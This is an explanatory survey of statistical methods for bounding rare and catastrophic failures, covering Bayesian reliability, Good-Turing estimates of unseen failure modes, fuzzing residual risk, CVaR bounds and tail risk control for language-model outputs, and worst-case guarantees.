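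Suppose an assessor is testing a system that is either flawless or fails each test independently with probability p. By Bayes's rule, n tests without a failure multiply the odds that the system is flawless by 1/(1 − p)^n. With 10,000 tests and a p of one in a million, that factor is 1.01. An assessor who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the tests would now put the probability that the system is flawless at 50.25%.

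A strong prior can still be right, but something other than the test has to justify it. One candidate is the record of the development method. Suppose all n products of a method have met their requirement, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method. The probability that the next product will meet its requirement is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because a new product is never quite like the old ones. They found that adding a long test without failures to such a record improves the result, but not dramatically.

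In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts are then about the test itself, such as whether the program that checks the answers is always right. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, often a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. In a rewrite, they would put more emphasis on how confident one can be in a claim, and they saw advantages in arguing from the probability that a system contains no faults.

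### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good reason to think that a program is free of dangerous faults, yet have no idea how often it would fail if it did contain one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then takes the least favourable result across all priors compatible with those beliefs.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, solved the case where the only stated belief is a probability P that the system is flawless. They prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − P, on a single failure probability q. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m inputs cause no failure is then

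( P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m) ) / ( P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n ),

and the assessor takes the value of q that makes this smallest. It is neither 0 nor 1. If q were 0, the system would never fail, and if it were 1, a single clean test would have ruled it out. For m = n and P = 0.5, the worst q is about 0.9/n. In other words, the worst-case prior places the doubt just where n tests are likely to miss it.

Having a prior improves the forecast. With P = 0.5, a system that has handled n inputs without failure will handle another n with a probability of at least 83%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. With P = 0.9, this lower bound is 97%, but it drops as the forecast reaches further ahead. It is 93% over ten times as many inputs as in the test and 90.5% over a hundred times as many, and in the long run it falls to 90%, the assessor's original P. However long the test, the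 remaining 10% could belong to a q too small for it to detect.

P is still very useful for a long-lived system. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor could demonstrate a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000, which by the rule of three takes 300,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. A justified 90% probability that the system is flawless gives the same assurance without any tests.

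A prior that treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally plausible is less cautious than it might seem. Its expected failure probability starts at one half but falls very quickly as tests succeed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares this uniform prior with a conservative analysis. Suppose that an assessor wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. With the uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean tests. Suppose instead that the assessor accepts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above. The worst prior that fits these three probabilities requires 46,861 clean tests. The uniform prior requires less than a tenth as many only because it also specifies how probability is spread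 within each range, which nobody had any reason to believe.

If the assessor has stated only P, one failure during testing proves that the system is not flawless. q could then be close to 1, so the guaranteed reliability drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, since people do withdraw a product from service when a supposedly impossible failure occurs. With the uniform prior, one failure only raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,229, on the cautious assumption that the repair has not made the system any more reliable.

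So the method's usefulness depends on where P comes from. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on a series of similar products that turned out to be free of faults, or on verification steps known to catch a high percentage of faults. Both are difficult because nobody can be certain that a past product had no faults. Other researchers had proposed assuming that any fault causes failures with at least some known probability. Enough tests without a failure would then make it very likely that the product has no faults. But one can rarely show that such a minimum exists, and assuming it excludes the possibility of very rare failures.

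A high P is especially hard to justify for machine learning. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that Bayesian claims about self-driving cars need very strong prior beliefs, stronger than the learned part of the car can support. It proposes adding a separate safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, so that the strong belief is about this subsystem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer deploys cars in stages and uses the conservative formulas to forecast safe operation over a limited period. Each stage without a failure supports a stronger forecast for the next. This evidence comes from cars already on the road, so their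 passengers bear the risk that earlier tests could not exclude.

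## Many rare failure modes, and deployments larger than the test

A failure missed in testing matters more when the system goes on to process more inputs, and deployments are usually far larger than tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. An evaluation can therefore miss failures that will occur in deployment, even if both sets of queries come from the same distribution.

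### Absent from the test, present in deployment

A failure mode is a set of inputs on which the system fails for the same reason. Suppose that a random input falls into one such set with probability p. As before, n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). By the same reasoning, N inputs in deployment include at least one from the set with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1 − e^(−Np). The test inputs are independent of the deployment inputs, so the two probabilities multiply:

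P(absent from the test, present in deployment) ≈ e^(−np) × (1 − e^(−Np)).

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) derive the same formula in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They use the term "hidden-mode regime" for cases where np is far below 1 while Np is around 1 or more.

The clinic's catastrophic program is such a case, with a p of 1 in 100 million. Suppose the clinic tests it on a million messages and a national health service then runs it on a billion. Then np = 0.01 and Np = 10, and the formula gives 0.990 × 0.99995, or about a 99% chance that the test shows no disasters and the deployment has at least one. The health service can expect ten, each with a loss of a million units.

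This result holds for a wide range of p. For these values of n and N, the probability is above 50% for every p between about 1 in 1.4 billion and 1 in 1.4 million. Rarer failure modes probably won't occur in deployment, and testers will probably catch more common ones.

The ratio of N to n matters most. If the deployment is the same size as the test, the probability is at most 25%, whatever p is. It can reach 72% if the deployment is ten times as large, 95% at a hundred times and 99% at a thousand times. This is an argument for deploying in stages, as in confidence bootstrapping, with each stage no larger than the test and all earlier stages combined.

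### Ten thousand ways to fail

Suppose a system has 10,000 separate failure modes, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring on a given input. Any given one is unlikely to appear in a test of ordinary size, but together they make the system fail on about one input in 1,000.

A test of 10,000 inputs will then show about ten failures. Ten failures form 45 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a mode, so all ten have different modes more than 99% of the time. Suppose the developers repair all ten perfectly and break nothing else. Each repair removes 1 in 10 million from the failure probability, so together they lower it from 0.001 to 0.000999. Testing another 10,000 inputs will again show about ten failures, nearly all of them new.

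If one mode had accounted for the entire failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the test would also have shown about ten failures, but a single repair would have removed them all. The two systems have the same expected risk, but repairing the failures found in the test would reduce it far more in the system with one failure mode.

If developers fix every failure mode that n tests reveal, the remaining failure probability is on average the sum of p × (1 − p)^n over all modes. For the 10,000 modes, this is about 0.001 × e^(−n/10,000,000). It takes about 7 million tests to halve the failure probability and about 46 million to reduce it to a hundredth.

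*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the same point about self-driving cars. Suppose two cars each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles.

| | Car with 100 kinds of surprise | Car with 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds that appear in testing | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
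| After fixing everything found | with luck, no surprises left | one surprise per 1.01 million miles |

A billion miles of testing would thus make the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise only about 1% safer. Nobody knows in advance which of the two cars a manufacturer has built. Koopman tentatively suspects that the real world has a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds of event make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if the tail is heavy.

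### Estimating what nobody has seen

The test results give some evidence of which case applies, because ten failures of ten different kinds look different from ten of the same kind. The Good-Turing estimate uses this evidence to approximate the missing mass, which is the combined probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the sample. The estimate is the number of modes that appeared exactly once, divided by n.

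In the example, ten modes each appeared once in 10,000 tests, so the estimate is 10/10,000, or 0.001. The true missing mass, which is the total failure probability of the 9,990 unseen modes, is 0.000999. The testers have estimated this total closely, but they can't identify any of the unseen modes.

It works because a mode of probability p appears exactly once in n tests with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over all modes and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate,

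Σ p × (1 − p)^(n−1),

which is exactly the average missing mass after n − 1 tests. The estimate is therefore right on average, except that it is one test out of date. Nothing in the argument requires the modes to be equally likely, or anyone to know how many there are.

The estimate also gives the right answer for Koopman's cars. Both meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. For the car with 100 kinds, hardly any kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once, so the estimate is one per 1.01 million miles, the same figure Koopman gives for the car after its repairs.

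### How far off the estimate can be

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, collect the known error bounds and add sharper ones. On average, the estimate differs from the missing mass by at most 1/n. For a single sample, an earlier theorem by McAllester and Schapire guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the error is at most

2/n + √( 2 ln(3/delta) / n ) × ( 1 + 2 ln(3n/delta) ).

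With 10,000 tests and delta = 0.05, this comes to 0.79, which is useless for a missing mass of 0.001. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, ignoring terms that shrink faster than 1/n. They also prove that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below about 0.25/n. For 10,000 tests, 0.618/n corresponds to a typical error of 0.008, eight times the missing mass.

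But no one would consider deploying a system that resembled their worst case. It is close to a distribution with slightly more than n equally likely values, where values making up about 43% of the probability are still unseen after n draws. Rajaraman and colleagues also give a formula for the error under a given distribution, and for the 10,000 modes it yields a typical error of about 0.0003. So the testers would usually get an estimate between 0.0007 and 0.0013, which is accurate enough for them to see that their ten repairs have achieved almost nothing.

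The developers can also estimate how much probability they remove by repairing the modes that appeared once. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) gives a general estimate for the combined probability of the values that appeared exactly k times, which is the number of values that appeared k + 1 times, multiplied by k + 1 and divided by n. The repairs are the case k = 1. In the example, almost no mode appears twice, so the estimate is nearly always zero, and the true value is one in a million. Yi's guarantee for 10,000 tests allows a typical error of about 0.05, so here too the estimate does much better than its worst-case bound.

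The method breaks down when the combined probability of the failure modes is below about 1/n, just as the sample average did for the catastrophic program. If the 10,000 modes had a combined probability of one in a million, the estimate from 10,000 tests would nearly always be zero, and otherwise about a hundred times too high. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives conditions under which the estimate's relative error shrinks as the sample grows, and cites a proof that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution. After a test with no failures, testers have to return to the rule of three and its cap of about 3/n.

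### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers use the Good-Turing estimate in fuzzing, where a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. When it finds none, the testers want to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input will reveal a bug. Applying the estimate to crashes doesn't help, because it relies on the number of crashes seen exactly once, which is zero.

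To get around this, Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the program as a species and estimates the probability that the next input will discover a new one. The inverse of that probability is the expected number of inputs before the next discovery. A hundred hours into one campaign, a simple estimate of the probability was about 2 in 100 million, or one new path per 50 million inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* now teaches the method to quantify the risk that remains when a campaign finds no bugs.

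The discovery probability is an upper bound on the residual risk if every undiscovered bug counts as something new to discover. In practice, fuzzers record which code has run. Triggering a bug that needs one unusual value on a line that has already run thousands of times runs no new code, so it may not be counted as a discovery.

Where the bound does hold, it can be very loose, because one run of a program covers many pieces of code and all of them may be new. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program with a rarely used branch about a thousand steps long. When the 100th run enters that branch, the number of pieces of code covered exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21. This number estimates how many new pieces the next run will cover, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability. *A Good-Turing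 estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) derives a confidence interval for this kind of quantity that holds for every sample size. To get a probability, Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code covered exactly once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 0.03.

They compared both estimates on eight real programs by letting the fuzzer continue and counting how many later inputs reached new code. In one 24-hour campaign on the font library Freetype2, 425 pieces of code had been covered exactly once, in 59 different runs. When the fuzzer ran the same number of inputs again, 58 reached new code. The corrected estimate of 59 was almost exactly right, and the original estimate of 425 was about seven times too high. The correction helped less for Libpng, an image library. After six hours, the corrected estimate was nine discoveries but the fuzzer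 made only one, as can easily happen when an estimate rests on a handful of events.

Lee and Böhme also tested four programs with bugs the fuzzer could find within a day, so they could measure the residual risk itself. The average error of the corrected estimate was still 39 to 348 times the true risk, depending on the program, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for the original estimate. Most new code contains no bug, so the estimates were too high. A tester who relies on them will stop testing too late, which is safer than stopping too early.

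The opposite mistake occurs when the inputs are not independent. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations on it, so the input distribution changes with every discovery. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that this makes the standard estimates substantially too low. Lee and Böhme tried one of that paper's adjusted estimators, which restarts its count after each discovery, and it was still too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. Steering a test towards weak spots finds more bugs, but the number of one-off discoveries then no longer measures the remaining risk.

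*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects this kind of counting for security flaws, partly because of the lack of independence and partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. The second objection applies to any failure mode. If testers file all ten failures from the earlier example under "misread the message", no mode appears exactly once and the estimate falls from 0.001 to zero. Yi's error bounds help in part, because they hold under any rule for which failures count as similar, even if the groups overlap. But the testers have to choose the rule before they see the data, and a convenient rule can still group failures that need separate repairs.

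### What ten mild failures say about the rest

Suppose that the ten failures in the 10,000 tests were all harmless. They are a random sample of the system's failures, so they give some evidence about severity. If half of all failures were severe, the probability of seeing ten harmless ones would be about 1 in 1,000. But the exact formula behind the rule of three still allows up to 26% of failures to be severe, with 95% confidence. At the observed failure rate of 0.001, that would be a severe failure rate of 0.00026, so a billion inputs could still bring about 260,000 severe failures.

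A single catastrophic mode is even harder to detect. If one of the 10,000 modes is catastrophic and the others are trivial, the catastrophic one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in the test, but a billion inputs would trigger it about 100 times. The Good-Turing estimate is about 0.001 whether or not that mode exists. It would also be about 0.001 if the system had a million modes, each with probability one in a billion, but repairing those would take a hundred times as many tests.

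We can therefore estimate the combined probability of the unseen modes from a random sample, down to about 1/n, but we can't tell which inputs they contain or whether any of them is catastrophic.

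## Guarantees on the worst fraction of cases

Testers who worry about severe errors can bound the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, or the worst one in a million, instead of over all inputs. They can compute these bounds from a random sample without knowing anything about how the system works, but the sample size limits how small the worst fraction can be.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk for a worst fraction beta is the smallest number u such that at most a fraction beta of cases have a loss above u. If the value at risk for the worst 5% is 3 units, at least 95% of cases cost 3 units or less, but the rest could cost any amount. CVaR, the average loss within the worst fraction beta, does take account of how bad those cases are. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that one can compute it by trying different cutoffs u:

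CVaR = minimum over u of [ u + (mean excess over u) / beta ],

where the excess is the amount by which a loss exceeds u, or zero if it does not. Raising u by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also lowers the second term by the same amount times P(loss > u)/beta. So the total falls as long as more than a fraction beta of cases exceed u, and rises once fewer do. The minimum is therefore at the value at risk, where the expression equals the average over the worst fraction beta. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that the formula needs no continuity assumption, so it also works when many cases have exactly the same loss.

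Suppose a system causes a loss of B with probability p and no loss otherwise, and p is at most beta. The expression in brackets is then pB/beta + u(1 − p/beta), which is smallest at u = 0. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, uses this to get CVaR = pB/beta. For the clinic's three programs, which all have an expected loss of 0.01, the results are:

| Program | Value at risk, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 1% | Value at risk, worst 1 in a million | CVaR, worst 1 in a million |
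|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fallible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |

The catastrophic program looks like the best of the three when judged by value at risk at 1 in a million, and it would even if the disaster caused a loss of a trillion units. CVaR at 1% distinguishes the steady program from the other two but is the same for those two. All the losses of either program fall within its worst 1% of cases, so its CVaR is its expected loss divided by 0.01. The two programs have different CVaRs only when beta is below 1%, and the catastrophic program's CVaR reaches the full million only when beta is as small as 1 in 100 million. Whoever sets beta therefore needs some idea of how rare the catastrophe is.

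### How many tests fall in the tail

To estimate CVaR for the worst 1% from 10,000 tests, a tester averages the 100 largest losses. The other 9,900 only help locate the cutoff. For the worst 1 in 10,000, the estimate is the largest loss.

CVaR is also the highest average that reweighting the cases can produce when no case counts for more than 1/beta times its normal weight. One test can therefore move the sample CVaR by as much as B/(n × beta), compared with B/n for the ordinary average. Mansouri proves that this limit is exact, up to a ceiling of B, and gives the statistical error of a CVaR estimate as roughly B/√(n × beta). For the worst 1%, testers thus need about 100 times as many tests as they would to estimate an average with the same precision.

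Testing many cases in the tail doesn't help if the catastrophe isn't among them. When the catastrophic program runs on a million messages, the worst 1% contains 10,000 messages. The true CVaR is 1, but the sample CVaR is zero in 99 out of 100 such runs, because they contain no disaster, and 100 in nearly all the others, because they contain one.

Small tail fractions require even more tests if losses have no maximum. Mulumudi and colleagues study losses assuming only that some moment, such as the variance, is finite. In the finite-variance case, their error bound is proportional to 1/(beta × √n), so a tail fraction a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many tests for the same bound. They prove that no method of choosing a model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also show that a single observation can change which of two models has the lower sample CVaR, even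 when their true CVaRs are far apart. The probability of this is small, but it shrinks only as a power of the sample size.

### A generalization bound for CVaR

These difficulties carry over to systems that learned from the same data. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, consider losses between 0 and 1. Write C for the CVaR measured on the sample. With probability at least 1 − 2 × delta over the draw of the sample,

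CVaR ≤ C + √( 27CK / (5n × beta) ) + 2eC + 27K / (5n × beta).

As in other PAC-Bayes bounds, the left side is an average over systems drawn from the learned weighting of the candidates. The complexity penalty K equals KL + ln(J/delta), where KL measures how far training moved the weighting and J is log₂(n/beta), rounded up.

The square-root term is the main margin when the measured CVaR is well above zero. The term 2eC arises because the proof turns CVaR into an ordinary mean by reweighting the cases. The weights average exactly 1 over the whole distribution but only approximately 1 over a sample, and e limits the discrepancy:

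e = √( ln(J/delta) / (2n × beta) ) + ln(J/delta) / (3n × beta).

If the sample contains no losses, C is zero and the bound reduces to 27K/(5n × beta). With 10,000 tests, beta = 1% and delta = 0.025 (which gives 95% confidence), K is about 6.7 if training changed nothing, so that KL is zero. The bound then certifies a CVaR of at most 0.36. For the worst 1 in 1,000 cases (beta = 0.1%), the same loss-free sample gives a bound of 3.7, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

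With a KL of 10,000, as in the earlier example of a bound on the average, the bound for the worst 1% of cases would fall below 1 only after about 5.4 million examples with no errors. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) extends the approach to a wider class of risk measures. These measures still limit the weight of any case to a fixed multiple of its normal weight, which for CVaR is 1/beta.

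### Controlling quantiles and tails from a sorted list of losses

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gives a more direct method for a finished system and fresh test data. The method sorts the n measured losses and, for each one, computes a lower limit on the share of all cases whose loss is no larger. With probability at least 1 − delta, these limits all hold at once, whatever the distribution of losses, because each limit depends only on the loss's position in the sorted list.

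The method uses the limits to build a step function based on the most pessimistic assumptions. It treats any loss between two measured losses as the higher one, and assigns all the remaining probability above the largest measured loss to the largest possible loss, B. The tester then uses the step function to compute upper bounds on the value at risk, CVaR or any other weighted average of quantiles. With confidence 1 − delta, all these bounds are correct at once, so an auditor can ask for a different measure afterwards without new tests.

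For the largest measured loss alone, the rule of three says that up to about 3/n of cases could lie above it, at 95% confidence. The other limits have to hold too, so the share left over in practice is at least this large. It adds at least 3B/(n × beta) to the cap on CVaR, or 0.03 × B for 10,000 tests and the worst 1% of cases.

The cap on CVaR depends heavily on the statistic used to build the staircase. The older Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality uses the same margin at every point on the list. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the worst 1.4% of cases are all assigned the maximum loss, B, and the cap on CVaR for the worst 1% is also B. The Berk-Jones statistic has narrower margins near the ends of the list, and Snell and colleagues adapted it to concentrate on the tail.

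One experiment tested the methods on a network that recognizes 80 kinds of objects in photographs. The methods chose the threshold at which the network reports an object, using a loss that combined missed objects and false alarms. Over 1,000 trials at 95% confidence, the tightest upper bound on the average loss was 0.055, against an actual average of 0.048. The tightest bound on CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound on CVaR was 1, the largest possible value.

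### Tail control for language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses these bounds to choose a prompt for a chatbot. In its example, an organization has 25 candidate prompts and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies will have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method tests every candidate on the same sample of user queries and returns those that meet the requirement, if any do. The organization can then pick the most helpful one. This guarantee bounds value at risk, so the remaining 7.5% of replies could be arbitrarily toxic. A guarantee on CVaR would limit their average toxicity.

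*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) controls CVaR by filtering replies. Human raters are too slow to check every reply, so a model scores toxicity and the system accepts only replies that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operators sample prompts, generate several replies to each, and have people rate every reply. At each possible threshold, they take the worst human rating for each prompt among the replies that would pass, estimate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts, and add a margin of error. They choose the highest threshold up to which this total stays below the target. In use, the language model generates replies until one passes.

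The guarantee applies to the human ratings even if the automatic scores disagree badly with them. Poor scores only mean the model has to generate more replies before one passes. Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with 40 replies to each from the model Llama 2 7B. One toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automatic scorer. They set thresholds on 60% of the prompts and measured CVaR on the rest, for the worst 50%, 25% and 10%. CVaR stayed within the targets, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. Even the smallest tail contained 600 of the prompts used to set the thresholds.

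But their theorem holds only in the limit of a large sample. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested Chen and colleagues' method with 200 calibration cases, only 40 of which fall in the worst 20%. The tasks were outlining polyps in medical images, recognizing objects in photographs and recognizing emotions in text, and the loss was the share of missed items. The target was a CVaR of at most 0.4 with 90% confidence. The method met it in only about 84% of 1,000 trials on each task.

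The staircase methods met the target in every trial, but for the photographs they reported about seven objects per picture to avoid missing any, compared with 3.3 for a new method by Shi and colleagues. The new method met the target in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials, depending on the task. It uses the n sorted calibration losses to divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If no two losses are equal, every way of distributing a batch of future losses over these bins is equally likely, so one can calculate how often the batch will be bad. The method counts each future loss as if it were at the top of its bin. On average, one future loss in n + 1 lands in the highest bin, whose top is again the largest possible loss.

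### When outcomes are missing

All these methods assume that the tester learns the loss on every sampled case. But a lender finds out whether a loan would be repaid only if it grants the loan, and a hospital may never hear about complications that another hospital treated. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited data with such gaps can leave CVaR undetermined.

Suppose outcomes are either 0 or 1 and only a quarter of cases have a recorded outcome, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half of the recorded cases. If all the unrecorded outcomes are 0, the first predictor is wrong on 12.5% of all cases, which gives a CVaR of 0.25 for the worst half. The second is wrong on 87.5%, which gives a CVaR of 1. If all the unrecorded outcomes are 1, these figures swap. More records of the same kind could never show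 which predictor is better.

An assessor can narrow the range by assuming that hidden outcomes are not too different from recorded ones. Mansouri limits the ratio of the odds of a 1 among hidden cases to the odds among recorded cases with the same known characteristics. If that ratio is between 1/2 and 2 in the example, the hidden share of 1s is between 1/3 and 2/3. Each predictor's CVaR is then between 0.75 and 1, so the assessor still can't tell which predictor is better. In simulations with the same limit but a different loss, raising the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000 shrank the average width of the certified range from 0.614 to 0.147. More data could not have brought it below 0.095, the width that remains because of the missing outcomes.

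Mansouri also examined 390,644 loan applications made to LendingClub in 2012, of which only 53,367 had a known repayment outcome. Three models predicted default, with a squared-error loss. On the loans with known outcomes, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest CVaR for the worst 5%, at 0.661. For all applicants, it had the highest estimated CVaR, at 0.813, compared with 0.805 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.733 for gradient boosting. The other two models kept the same order relative to each other. The estimates for all applicants assume that rejected applicants would have repaid like accepted ones with the same characteristics. They also rely on extrapolation, because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below LendingClub's minimum and none of those received a loan.

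To check the method against known answers, Mansouri hid about 55% of the known outcomes in 20 different ways and compared the models again. Assuming that hidden cases were like recorded ones produced a verdict in all 120 comparisons, but 16 were wrong. With the correct limit on the difference between hidden and recorded cases, the method settled 37 of the 60 comparisons for the worst 5%, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. An assessor can also reduce the ambiguity by recovering some of the hidden outcomes. At a fixed cutoff, recovering the 16% that mattered most for the tail removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, while recovering a random 16% removed only 16%.

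### What a tail guarantee adds to an average

With zero-one loss, a tail guarantee adds no information, because CVaR is the smaller of R/beta and 1, so the expected risk R determines it for every beta. A tail guarantee becomes informative when losses vary in size. Snell and colleagues mention using CVaR to measure fairness, because CVaR for the worst 1% of cases also limits the average loss in any group that makes up at least 1% of cases, even if nobody has identified the group in advance. For the clinic's steady program, an expected loss of 0.01 guarantees only that such a group's average loss is at most 1, while a CVaR of 0.01 guarantees that it is at most 0.01.

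For a rare catastrophe, however, the tail guarantee needs as much testing as the average did. Suppose that the catastrophic program has passed a million tests without any loss. At 95% confidence, the probability of a loss could still be about 3 in a million, and every such loss could be a million units. The formula pB/beta then gives these caps:

| Cases averaged over | True value | Best cap after a million clean tests |
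|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 3 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 300 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Worst 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

No method can improve on these caps without further assumptions, because none can improve on the rule of three. In the first three rows, the cap is 300 times the true value, because dividing by beta increases both by the same factor. In the last row, the cap is the largest possible loss, so the test has established nothing about the worst 1 in a million cases.

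A test without failures gives information about the worst fraction beta of cases only if it includes more than about 3/beta cases. For the worst 1 in 100 million, which is as rare as the catastrophe, that means about 300 million cases. Learning about so small a fraction from fewer random tests requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, as in extreme value theory.

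## Guarantees that cover every input

A bound on the average, or on the worst fraction of cases, always allows a catastrophe that is rare enough. A worst-case guarantee avoids this by capping the loss on every input in a specified set, however improbable. The set might be all messages of up to 100 words, or all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a certain amount. The guarantee doesn't require knowing how often each input occurs, and the same cap applies to expected risk and CVaR under any distribution over the set.

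Tests alone cannot provide a guarantee that covers every input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible messages of exactly 100 words, and testers will never try more than a tiny share of them. As with the flawed and flawless systems earlier, a second program could behave identically except that it fails catastrophically on one untried message, and its test record would be the same. So test results imply nothing about an untested input unless some assumption links the two.

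### A smoothness example

The simplest such assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar losses. A loss is Lipschitz with constant S if moving the input by a distance s changes the loss by at most S × s.

A hypothetical heating controller receives one sensor reading, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its loss also lies between 0 and 1. Its engineers know that S is 10. They divide the range of readings into 100 equal cells and test the midpoint of each. Every possible reading is then within 0.005 of a tested one, so its loss is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 above a measured loss. If the largest measured loss is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.07 on every reading. This bound has no delta because it doesn't depend on chance.

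Suppose the controller now takes d readings, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one reading. Each test covers a cube with sides of 0.01, so covering the whole input space takes 100^d tests. Fewer tests would leave a gap, and a loss that was zero at every test but rose with slope 10 between them would exceed 0.05 in that gap.

| Number of readings | Tests for a margin of 0.05 on every input | Tests for a margin of 0.05 on the average, at 95% confidence |
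|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 1 million | 600 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 600 |
| 784 (an image of 28 by 28 pixels) | 10^1568 | 600 |

The last column comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not involve d. For a single reading, the worst-case guarantee takes less work than the other guarantee.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on S. If S were 0.1 instead of 10, one test at the centre would cover every input in any number of dimensions. But tests cannot establish S, because they can miss a narrow spike between two tested inputs. Engineers have to derive it from how the system works, and many systems have no useful S. For example, adding the word "not" to a message can reverse its meaning, and zero-one loss jumps straight from 0 to 1.

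### Learning a network to uniform accuracy

Knowing more about the function than its slope might help. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) studies a learner who knows that the unknown function is a neural network of a given size, built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The learner gets the function's exact value at m points and may choose each point after seeing the earlier values. The learner must be able to reconstruct every network of that size with an error of at most ε at every point of the unit cube.

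Let the network have d inputs, L layers of at most 3d units each, and coefficients no larger than c. For ε = 1/1024, Berner and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least

m ≥ 2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, the network has only about 11,000 coefficients, but the formula gives about 10^160 samples. The universe contains far fewer atoms than that.

The proof resembles the argument about the gap between tests. A network of this size can produce a bump, a function that is zero everywhere except in one small cube. If the cube's side length is a small enough multiple of m^(−1/d), any m samples miss at least one such cube. The learner cannot distinguish a network with a bump there from one that outputs zero everywhere, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the bump's height. Random sampling does not help, because any set of m samples misses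 at least half of the possible bumps on a regular grid. Larger coefficients and more layers allow steeper and therefore taller bumps, so the number of samples needed grows with c and L.

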